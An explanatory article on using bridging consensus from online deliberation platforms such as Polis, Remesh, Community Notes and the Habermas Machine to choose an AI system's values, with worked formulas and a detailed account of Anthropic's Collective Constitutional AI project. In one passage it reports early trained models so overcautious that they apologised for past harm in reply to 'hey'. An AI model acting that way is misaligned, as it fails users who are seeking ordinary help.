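# Using consensus from online deliberation to set AI values, and what is lost when opinions are reduced to one axis

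## What is a bridging consensus, and why use one to set an AI system's values?

On online deliberation platforms, large groups of people discuss a question by writing short statements and voting on one another's. Software then groups participants who vote alike and looks for statements that several groups approve. When groups that usually disagree approve the same statement, that agreement is called a bridging consensus. Governments have used this method to consult citizens since the mid-2010s, and AI developers and researchers have since adopted it to choose the values that an AI system should follow.

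A chatbot cannot avoid taking positions. If someone asks it whether assisted dying is wrong, any reply, including a refusal, will suit some people's values better than others'. To shape these replies, a developer's staff write guidelines for good answers, paid raters pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Unless the developer arranges otherwise, a small number of people whom the public never chose decide how the model talks to everyone. Models also have leanings that nobody intended. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence of a systematic bias toward Western cultural values.

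There are several ways to decide whose values a model should follow. The developer can leave the matter to each user, so that the model adapts to whoever is typing, though some of the results affect other people. It can decide alone and answer for the decision, which is roughly the default. It can defer to experts, such as ethicists or doctors, who know the subject better than most people but have no mandate from the public. It can hold a vote and follow the majority, which may leave 49% of the public with a model whose rules they rejected. Proponents of bridging want the developer to ask a broad public and adopt the rules that opposing camps both accept.

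### One participant's session

The best-known platform is Polis, an open-source web application begun in 2012. By the time of *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), people had used it in thousands of conversations tied to policy making. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Polis*, and a made-up case shows what taking part is like.

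Suppose an AI developer uses Polis to ask how its assistant should handle contested political questions, and Ana follows the link. She reads a prompt, which is a brief description of what the organisers want to hear about. Then she sees one statement, usually in another participant's words, and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Once she has voted, the next statement appears. Some of the early ones come from the organisers, who can seed the conversation so that the first arrivals have something to vote on. The order is semi-random, with better odds for statements that help to locate Ana among the other participants, that already attract agreement, or that are new and short of votes. She can stop after ten votes or carry on for hundreds. If nobody has yet said what she thinks, she types a statement of her own, ideally one that holds a single opinion, and it joins the pool for others to vote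 on. (A moderator may have to approve it first, depending on the settings.)

Ana cannot reply to anyone. If she dislikes a statement, she can only vote it down or write a better one. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of threaded discussion among the design constraints of such platforms.

It is debatable whether this counts as deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish deliberation, in which people reflect, justify themselves to each other and sometimes change their minds, from merely adding up preferences. Ana never has to give a reason. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) likewise find that few existing methods for capturing collective opinion do much to make participants reflect. The platforms do, however, allow far more people to take part. An in-person citizens' assembly typically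 has between 50 and 200 members, whereas some Polis conversations have drawn tens of thousands of participants and millions of votes.

### The vote matrix, opinion groups and opinion embeddings

Polis records everyone's votes in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It stores an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. A cell stays empty if the participant never saw the statement, and in a real conversation most cells are empty. Here is a matrix for Ana and four other invented participants.

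| | "The assistant should say which side it thinks is right." | "The assistant should decline political questions." | "The assistant should set out each side's best arguments." | "The assistant should give its own view only if asked twice." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Chloe | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Eva | −1 | +1 | +1 | |

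Ana, Ben and Chloe form one opinion group, a set of participants who vote alike, and Dev and Eva form another. Any two members of the same group cast opposite votes on at most one statement, while any two people from different groups did so on at least two. In a real conversation, Polis finds between two and five such groups using only the votes. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times, so it would exclude all five people in this example. Researchers can also fix the groups in advance, for example by political party.

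The four numbers in Ana's row can serve as coordinates. This makes the row a simple opinion embedding, which is a list of numbers that places a person in a space where nearness is meant to reflect agreement. Statements can have places in the same kind of space, near the people who agree with them. A conversation with 500 statements gives each person 500 coordinates, which nobody can draw, so Polis compresses them into a two-dimensional map and looks for groups there. Embeddings can also come from data other than votes on statements. Facebook computes one for each user from that person's social network and history of interactions, as Goldberg and colleagues describe.

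Opinions can be compressed to one number per person, for example by subtracting each participant's vote on the second statement in the table from their vote on the first. Ana, Ben and Chloe then score +2, and Dev and Eva score −2. This one-dimensional embedding separates the two groups perfectly, but Chloe gets the same score as Ana and Ben, so the scores no longer show her objection to the third statement. Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, also uses a single axis. It gives each user and each note one number for viewpoint, and the axis is whatever divides the raters most, which need not be left versus right. Its raters judge whether a fact-checking note is helpful rather than voting on values, so findings about Community Notes apply to AI values only where the two tasks are alike in the ways relevant to the finding.

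### Majority, unanimity, compromise and bridging

People often use "consensus" to mean several different things, including majority support and unanimity. In the table, the statement that the assistant should say which side is right has majority support, with three votes out of five, but all three come from the same group. None of the four statements has unanimous support, which would require that nobody objects.

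A compromise lies between two demands, but there is no guarantee that anyone will accept it. For example, the proposal that the assistant give its view only if asked twice is a compromise between speaking up and staying silent, and none of the four people who saw it agreed with it.

The statement about setting out each side's best arguments has a bridging consensus behind it, because two of the three people in the first group and both people in the second approve it. It also has the highest overall approval in the table, at 80%, but that ranking depends on the group sizes. Suppose 100 participants voted in the same pattern, with 80 in the first group and 20 in the second. The statement that the assistant should take a side would then have 80% approval without any votes from the smaller group, while the statement about both sides' arguments would have about 73%. A ranking by overall approval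 would put the partisan statement first. Polis also offers a measure called group-aware consensus, which is highest when every group tends to agree with a statement. Small and colleagues present it as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

Bridging comes in degrees, since a group can approve a statement by a small or large margin. It also depends on how we divide people into groups. If we put Chloe in a group of her own, the statement that bridged two groups out of two now bridges two out of three.

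### Where the idea comes from

Designers of civic software rewarded agreement across divides before the practice had a settled name. YourView, a platform that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election, gave participants a credibility score that rose mainly when people who disagreed with them on the issue supported their comments. In 2015, according to the German site reframetech, the Taiwanese consultation platform vTaiwan used Polis to survey public opinion on the ride-hailing service UberX. Small and colleagues consider vTaiwan the most consequential use of their software, Polis, in government decisions.

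The general proposal came from the study of social media. Feeds that show people whatever they are most likely to click on or share tend to reward division. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Ovadya (2022) proposed promoting posts that opposing audiences approve of, and hoped this would reward people for writing them. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, extended the idea to discussion software and to meetings with a human facilitator. They define the goal as "an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides", and stress that this does not mean pushing everyone toward the centre or ending conflict.

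One sign a system might use to recognise bridging is diverse approval, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. The reasoning is partly psychological, since praise from an unexpected source may prompt a reader to reconsider. Such approval may also tend to go with accuracy and good faith. Goldberg and colleagues report that when Facebook's internal experiments ranked comments by positive reactions from dissimilar users, the comments were less polarising and included less bullying, and comment views rose by 0.69%. These are the company's own measurements of how pleasant its comment threads were, so by themselves they give little reason to base an AI system's values on the winning comments.

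The argument for using bridging to set an AI's values has a gap. Ovadya and Thorburn treat diverse approval as a proxy for trust and understanding, and an imperfect one, since puppy videos would also get plenty of it. A developer who turns bridging statements into rules for a model is instead using that approval to justify the rules. The natural argument for doing so is fairness. The same model answers people in every camp, and if every camp accepts a rule, the largest camp has not imposed it on the rest. This idea is old in political philosophy, and its best-known modern form sets a stricter standard than a vote matrix can check.

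### Rawls's overlapping consensus

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could hold together when its citizens will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) answered that they can share a conception of justice for their main institutions while each supports it from within a different worldview. In his model case, a religious believer accepts the conception because their faith teaches toleration, and a liberal in the tradition of Kant or Mill derives it from a general moral theory. A third person has no wider theory but finds the conception's political values weighty enough by themselves.

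Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves its interests. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century might both have accepted toleration when neither could win, but each held that a ruler ought to suppress heresy, so whichever faith became dominant would have abandoned it. In an overlapping consensus, each view supports the shared conception "for its own sake, or on its own merits". The test is whether that support would survive a shift in power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that the content of the shared conception comes from ideas in a democracy's public culture, such as the freedom and equality of citizens, rather than from a compromise among the worldviews that happen to be present.

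Dev agreed that the assistant should set out each side's best arguments. He may believe that people should make up their own minds. Or he may suspect that an opinionated assistant would favour the other party, and be happy for it to campaign for his own side if his friends ran the company. The vote matrix records a +1 in either case, so a developer can't tell from the votes whether a bridging consensus is an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense or only a truce. Rawls was also writing about constitutions and basic rights, and asking what citizens could endorse on due reflection, which takes much more than a click on one sentence among hundreds. His work is a respectable precedent for the bridging idea, but it doesn't show that a popular statement on Polis has the standing of an overlapping consensus.

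### Two questions

When this procedure is used to set an AI system's values, the agreement it finds may not be real. Most participants never vote on most statements, the groups depend on how the software maps participants, and those who take part may not resemble the public.

Even if the agreement is real, it does not necessarily settle what an AI should value. Revel and Pénigaud use the term "bridging hypothesis" for the assumption that a statement represents a population if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. They would let such results guide a public's thinking but not bind it. Ovadya and Thorburn themselves point out that some people on the left and some on the right share a prejudice against the same disadvantaged minority. A statement expressing that prejudice could win votes from both sides.

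## How do deliberation platforms find statements that opposed groups accept?

Suppose 150 people vote on two statements, with 100 in opinion group A and 50 in group B. Statement X gets agreement from 90 people in A and 20 in B, and statement Y from 70 in A and 35 in B. X wins on total votes, with 73% against 70%, but only 40% of group B agreed with it, while 70% of each group agreed with Y. Software designed to find a bridging consensus should rank Y first, which requires a way to divide people into groups and a formula that takes those groups into account.

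Polis infers groups of participants from their votes. Remesh, another deliberation platform, lets the organisers define the groups in advance. Community Notes places everyone on an axis instead of dividing them into groups. Some newer systems use a language model both to write the statements and to choose among them.

### Polis: groups from votes, then a product

Polis fills each empty cell in the vote matrix with the average vote on that statement, which can affect the results considerably when most cells are empty. It then compresses the matrix with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most. In the small matrix with Ana, Ben and the others, the statements about taking a side and about declining political questions would get the heaviest weights, with opposite signs, because those votes separate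 people most. Each participant's weighted total is their position on the first axis. The second axis is the combination that accounts for the most remaining difference, and the two axes form the map.

Filling empty cells with averages puts people who voted rarely near the middle of the map. As Small and colleagues explain, Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements in the conversation and C_p is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far from the centre. Early on, the correction can move people too far out, because Polis tends to show divisive statements first.

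Polis then groups participants by k-means clustering. The program puts k centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Polis first does this with 100 centres, mainly to reduce the data it needs to update the map on screen. It then tries merging the resulting clusters into two, three, four and five opinion groups, and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer participants are to their own group than to the others. The display changes only after a new number has been best four times in a row, so that groups don't keep splitting and merging as votes arrive.

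Now Polis can score the statements. The formula appears both in the 2021 description by Small and colleagues, who call the result group-aware consensus, and in the current documentation, The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. (The Computational Democracy Project is the non-profit behind Polis.) For each group, the software estimates the chance that a randomly chosen member would agree, and it multiplies the estimates together:

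group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Statement X scores 91/102 × 21/52, or about 0.36. Statement Y scores 71/102 × 36/52, or about 0.48, so Y wins.

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from counting too much. If nobody in a group has voted on a statement, the estimate for that group is 50%. If three members have voted and all agreed, it is 80%, whereas if 300 have voted and all agreed, it is more than 99%.

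Multiplying the groups' approval rates gives each group something close to a veto, however small it is. In a conversation with four groups, a statement that three groups approve at 95% and the fourth at 10% scores about 0.09, while a statement with 75% approval in all four scores about 0.32. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, and describes the typical winner as an option with 70–80% support in every group.

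A pass counts as a vote but not as an agree, so it lowers the score as much as a disagree does. A statement that confuses people can therefore get the same score as one that angers them. The score also shrinks as the number of groups grows. If 70% of each group agrees, it is 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. So the score is useful for ranking statements within one conversation, but a developer could not apply the same threshold to every consultation.

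Polis's semi-random order also influences which statements collect votes in the first place. The software draws each participant's next statement with a weight of

[P_agree × (1 − P_pass) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P_agree and P_pass are the estimated shares of agrees and passes so far. E is the statement's extremity, meaning how far from the centre of the map a person would be if they had agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. N is the number of votes it has received. The last term is a bonus for new statements, which starts at 9, falls to 2 after 15 votes and then approaches 1. After squaring, a new statement gets up to 81 times the weight it would have once the bonus has worn off. A statement that almost everyone rejects is rarely shown. This is a sensible use of people's limited patience, but a minority's statement has to win some early agreement to keep getting votes.

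The UberX consultation in Taiwan illustrates the method, though it predates this weighting. Close to 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repeated statements, and Polis dropped participants with fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 people and 98 statements. The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. The first axis, which captured that divide, accounted for 22% of the variance in the votes. The second accounted for 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. The map that Polis uses to find groups therefore omits more than 70% of the variance.

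Both groups nevertheless strongly favoured requiring liability insurance. Agreement also depended on wording. People in the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues credit the open format for revealing this, since a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed it. The open format also means that somebody has to write the acceptable version before Polis can find it.

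### Remesh: named groups and the lowest approval

Participants on Remesh answer open-ended questions, vote on whether they agree with other people's answers, and pick the better answer from pairs. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used Remesh in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* to draft guidelines on how AI assistants should deal with medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Konya works for Remesh, and the project was part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI.

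The organisers chose the groups beforehand, by age, gender, religion, race, political party and so on. Nobody can vote on hundreds of answers, so a machine-learning model predicts the votes that participants did not cast. The software then works out what share of each group agrees with each answer, and the score of an answer is the lowest of those shares:

b = min(a_1, a_2, …, a_N)

Here a_1 is the agreement in the first group, a_2 in the second, and so on. Statement X scores 0.40 and statement Y 0.70, so Y also ranks first under this formula. Konya and colleagues compare it to the max-min rule in welfare economics, often associated with Rawls, under which a society is only as well off as its worst-off member. The members here are groups.

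Named groups are easier for a developer to explain to the public than "Group B on the Polis map". Konya and colleagues, for example, reported that at least 72% of Democrats, of Independents and of Republicans supported each set of guidelines. One person can also count in several named groups at once. A retired Catholic woman affects the support rates for her age, religion and gender, whereas Polis puts her in a single group.

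The disadvantage is that the groups may not be opposed. If men and women vote alike on medical chatbots, high approval from both shows only that a statement is popular. The formula doesn't check whether the groups usually disagree, and that disagreement is part of what makes a consensus a bridging one. The organisers have to know where the divisions lie before they hear from any participants.

The results are hard to interpret for the same reason. The team recruited 200 to 300 people to supply the first round of views, drafted and revised the guidelines, and put them to about 1,000 people in a final vote. Overall support ran from 75% to 81% across the three topics, and the lowest support in any demographic group ran from 70% to 75%. The small gap might mean that selecting guidelines by their lowest approval across groups worked, or that these groups never disagreed much about how AI assistants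 should behave. The team chose vaccines as a topic because Americans disagree about them along party lines, which is some evidence for the first explanation. A second set of guidelines, chosen by plain majority and put to the same vote, would show which explanation is right.

When a statement's score is its lowest approval in any group, small groups can also make the score unstable. In a round with 250 participants, a religious group that makes up 4% of the sample has ten members, so if one member changes their mind, the group's approval moves by ten percentage points. If that group has the lowest approval, the score moves by the same amount.

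### Where the product and the minimum disagree

Both formulas rank Y above X, but they differ in how they score a fixed number of approvals. Generally, the minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, while the product of the two approval rates is highest when the same number of people approve in each group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them approve. The minimum is highest when 42 people from the larger group and 18 from the smaller one approve, which is 60% of each. The product is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is everyone in the smaller group but only 43% of the larger. The product is then 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the proportional split.

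This matters if the winning statement will become a rule, because a developer using Polis's score could choose one that most of the larger group did not approve over one that 60% of each group did. Here the product protects the minority too much. The minimum seems better when the claim is that every group accepts the rule. The product makes more sense for finding statements that connect many pairs of people across a divide, for instance to start a conversation between them.

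Blair and colleagues have a more basic objection to both platforms, which is that each relies on one fixed division of the participants. They propose letting every statement in the conversation draw its own line, between the people who approved it and everyone else. A statement's bridging score is then its average score across all of those lines. One version of this, which they call pairwise disagreement, turns out to have a simple interpretation. Take every pair of people who approve the statement, find the fraction of all statements on which the two differ, and add up the fractions. (The formal version also divides by a constant, which does not affect the ranking.)

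We can work out the totals for Ana's table by hand if we count anything other than "agree" as a non-approval. Ana, Ben, Dev and Eva approve the statement about setting out each side's best arguments. Ana and Ben each differ from Dev and from Eva on two of the four statements, so these four pairs contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 2. Ana, Ben and Chloe approve the statement that the assistant should take a side. Ana and Ben do not differ, and Chloe differs from each of them on one of the four statements, so the total is 0.5. The statement about best arguments therefore ranks higher, as we would want. The second total also includes the small difference between Chloe and the other two, which a division into two groups leaves out.

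### Community Notes: one axis and an intercept

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, as a pilot for a limited set of American Twitter users. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, all of them at Twitter, published the algorithm that decides which notes the public sees. It uses matrix factorisation, a method that explains each vote by a few learned numbers for the voter and for the thing voted on. A rating is 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and the model predicts it as

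predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The first term, μ, is the same for every rating and reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater's intercept, i_u, is that person's leniency. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note's intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint.

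The software adjusts these numbers together until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. Reversing the sign of every viewpoint would leave every prediction unchanged, so which political side gets positive numbers is arbitrary.

An invented example shows how the intercept can differ from a popularity score. Suppose μ is 0.30, all raters are equally lenient (i_u is 0), and nine raters out of ten have a viewpoint of +0.9 while the tenth has −0.9. A partisan note has a viewpoint of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.15. The model predicts a rating of 0.90 from each of the nine and 0.00 from the tenth, for an average of 0.81. A neutral note has a viewpoint of 0 and an intercept of 0.42, and the model predicts 0.72 from everyone. The partisan note therefore has a higher average rating than the neutral note, despite its lower intercept. Birdwatch labelled a note helpful if its intercept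 was at least 0.40 and not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings, so the public would have seen only the neutral note.

The software's fitting method makes a high intercept hard to get. It minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors and a penalty for large values, and the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03). If only one side likes a note, the software gets the lowest total by giving the note that side's viewpoint. If both sides like it, the viewpoint term doesn't help, because whatever it adds to the prediction for one side it subtracts for the other. Only the intercept can account for the ratings, so it rises despite the penalty. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty because they worried more about showing bad notes than about missing good ones.

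Film recommender systems use much the same equation, but they rely on the f_u·f_n term to predict what a particular viewer will like. Community Notes estimates that term so that it can exclude it from a note's score.

Wojcik and colleagues represented the viewpoint with one number rather than several because they had little data. After they removed notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, 7,088 notes remained, with a median of ten ratings each. With so few ratings, a model with more axes may fit noise. Adding a second number reduced the error on ratings held back for testing only from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add more numbers as the contributor base grew. Whether a single axis suits votes on values needs to be tested on such votes.

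After fitting the model and giving the notes provisional labels, the software excludes raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar check on people who write notes removed roughly half of the raters before the final fit. In fact-checking, this is a form of quality control, but it would be hard to justify in a consultation on values. A developer who did the same with votes on how an AI should behave would be removing people for disagreeing with the consensus before measuring it.

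In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing misleading tweets, some with a note attached and some without, to 7,387 Twitter users who were not contributors. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", the figure was 22%. Democrats rated the notes chosen by matrix factorisation about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the baseline methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

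These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The team used the December survey to choose the best of eight ranking algorithms, and the top scorer in such a comparison tends to have had some luck. In a second survey, in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and new notes, the reduction was about 26%, though the team had also set a lower threshold for including notes. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

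Only part of this applies to AI values. A misleading tweet contains a claim that a good note can correct, and the survey could measure whether people still believed it. A survey has no equivalent way to test the statement that an assistant should set out each side's best arguments. The finding about the parties is more relevant because it suggests that accounting for viewpoint can identify text with broader appeal than the text chosen by a simple supermajority.

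### Statements written by a language model

Polis, Remesh and Community Notes can score only text that people have submitted. If every statement is partisan, even the best one may score poorly. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write the statements instead.

Participants wrote their opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A model with 70 billion parameters read a group's opinions and drafted candidate consensus statements, and the members rated the drafts for agreement and quality. The team used these ratings to train the model to write statements with the highest expected approval. Before showing the group any drafts, the system also predicts how much each member would approve of each one and uses the predictions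 to rank them.

Ranking the drafts requires a rule for combining the predictions of each member's approval. The team tried several rules, from adding up everyone's approval to counting only the lowest. This last rule applies Remesh's minimum to individuals instead of groups, so members don't have to be divided into groups.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the trained model's statements to those of models that had only been given instructions. The full system also significantly outperformed a similarly trained one without the ranking step. Bakker and colleagues report that participants preferred the full system's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. This is a fairly weak test, because the writers were explaining their own views and not trying to please the group.

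In a more informative experiment, the team had the model draft some statements from only part of a group's opinions, without telling the participants. The members whose opinions it had not received were more likely to dissent from the result. What each person wrote therefore made a difference, and the model was not just producing pleasant generalities that anyone would accept. This is also a problem for a developer who wants to set values for the public, because almost everyone who will use the AI system is in the position of the omitted members. Their acceptance does not follow from the acceptance of the people whose opinions the model received.

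Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine develops this approach and adds a round of criticism. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how citizens reach agreement through free discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports a test of the system with 5,734 participants.

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, for example whether to lower the voting age to 16.
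2. One language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts for each member how they would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the winning statements.
5. The members rank these and write critiques of the top one. The system drafts a revised set from the critiques and repeats the election.
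6. The members rank the revised statements and choose between the best of them and the original winner.

The whole exchange takes about 15 minutes per question. The system counts votes with the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats each of the others wins. If no candidate does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method decides by the sizes of the victories.

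According to Tessler and colleagues, participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. Groups were also less divided after the sessions, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions with one another. The team removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

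The election is still a kind of majority rule. If the reward model predicts that three members of a group of five will rank the same draft first, that draft beats every other draft by at least three votes to two, and it wins even if the other two members rank it last. Polis's product and Remesh's minimum are meant to prevent this. Any bridging in the Habermas Machine therefore has to come from drafts that accommodate both sides or from the critiques. Consistent with this, the team found that the first-round statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the minority's views had more than proportional weight after the critiques.

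### Groups, axes and candidates

Each method takes some things as given and works out the rest.

| | Groups | Axes | Who writes the statements | Winning statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Two to five, from clustering the votes | Two | Participants and organisers | Highest product of group approval rates |
| Remesh | Organisers choose them, for example by age or party | None | Participants | Highest approval in its least favourable group |
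| Community Notes | None | One | Contributors | Any note whose intercept reaches the threshold |
| Habermas Machine | None, since each person has a predicted ranking | None | A language model, from participants' opinions | Winner of a simulated election |

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, complains that researchers have hardly examined which algorithms such platforms should use. The choice of algorithm can change which statement wins. The Computational Democracy Project warns that its own score can vary significantly with how participants are grouped, and concedes on its page *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to find the groups. Organisers could also define groups by how people responded to a few hand-picked statements.

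How a platform divides participants also affects who can block a statement. In Polis, a minority gets its own factor in the product only if the clustering puts its members in their own group. If they are scattered across the map, they just lower the other groups' approval rates a little. In Remesh, the same people have a veto if they share a religion or an age bracket. In Community Notes, they count as opposition on the main axis if their objection is related to it. If it isn't, they lower the intercept, and no one can tell their objection from a complaint about sloppy writing.

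In the Habermas Machine, how well a minority is represented depends on the language model. Polis and Community Notes can run without analyzing the text of statements, whereas Remesh relies partly on a language model to predict missing votes. Polis needed no changes to handle the Taiwanese consultation in Traditional Chinese because it uses only votes. The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts participants' preferences from what they wrote, and these simulated votes may be less accurate for people who write in dialect or a second language. These participants can object to the statement they are shown, but most of the drafts that lost the simulated election are never shown to a human voter.

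## How do consensus statements become the behaviour of an AI system?

A statement that scores highly on Polis has no effect on a chatbot until a developer uses it in training. The best-documented attempt to do this is Collective Constitutional AI, in which the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, collected rules from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. In a blog post with the same title, Anthropic is unusually frank about how many decisions its staff made along the way.

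The project used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, a model drafts answers, revises them to fit the principles and is then trained on the revisions. In the second stage, a grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial." The developer uses many of these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This method suits a public consultation because people can read a constitution and argue with it, as Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions*, whereas ratings of individual answers leave the values behind them unstated.

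### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The team hired a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read about it in the news in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having discussed generative AI in the past month.

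The team modified Polis so that most participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. The published lists show that at least nine of the seeds reappear in the final constitution, some almost word for word and some merged with similar statements. Five of these came from Anthropic's constitution. This suggests that the seeds made a material difference, although Huang and colleagues think that unlikely because participants added so many other statements. Participants did vote for the seeds that reappear, and might have written something similar unprompted. Still, the seeds account for some of the overlap between the two constitutions, which Huang and colleagues put at roughly half of the concepts.

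The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, duplicate or unintelligible, and those that a constitution could not put into effect, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, which had 708 and 386 members before the team removed invalid participants. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the approval rates in the two groups. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70 and no clear cutoff. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so it took statements from the top of the public's ranking until they also covered 95 ideas. The lowest-ranked statements it included scored 0.723, the score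 a statement gets if about 85% of each group agrees with it.

The standard for turning a statement into a rule was demanding because the team wanted a constitution about as long as Anthropic's. They knew that training worked with a constitution of roughly that length and did not know what would happen with a much longer one. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 150 ideas, less popular statements would have become rules.

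*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contains the objection that the process is a kind of majority rule. A statement that only the larger group liked could not have reached the threshold, but the objection does apply to a minority scattered across both groups, which could have lost on every statement.

The threshold also removed statements on the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution has no rule about that trade-off, though the trained model still has to answer people who ask about it.

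Next, three people independently merged statements with similar ideas, then settled their differences by consensus. They wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would, in a sense, have preserved majority opinion better, and is unsure whether merging them was the right choice. Finally, the team rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

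The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The team gave all 75 equal weight, so the principle in favour of the "least scary" response counted as much as the one against endorsing torture. Some principles conflict. For example, one favours answers that go along with the conversation "without filter", and another rules out advice on unlawful acts. The team left the model to resolve such conflicts.

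### Two models with different constitutions

The team trained two models, one on each constitution, to find out what the public's constitution changed. Both were the size of Claude Instant, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They had the same training data, number of training steps and random seeds, so any difference between them should come from the constitutions.

The staff still had decisions to make. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they responded to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful answers, so the team reduced the weight of the harmlessness data. The team also used the same prompts to train both models, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake". Nobody had written prompts with the public's principles in mind, and a principle about accessibility, for example, can influence training only if some prompt produces two answers that differ in accessibility.

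| | Model trained on the public's constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A gap of 22 points means that the higher-rated model would win about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent, which is fair for the first three rows. The harmlessness gap is only just statistically significant, and they read it as a slight advantage for Anthropic's constitution. (Their own table labels that row "harmfulness", so even the direction is a little uncertain.)

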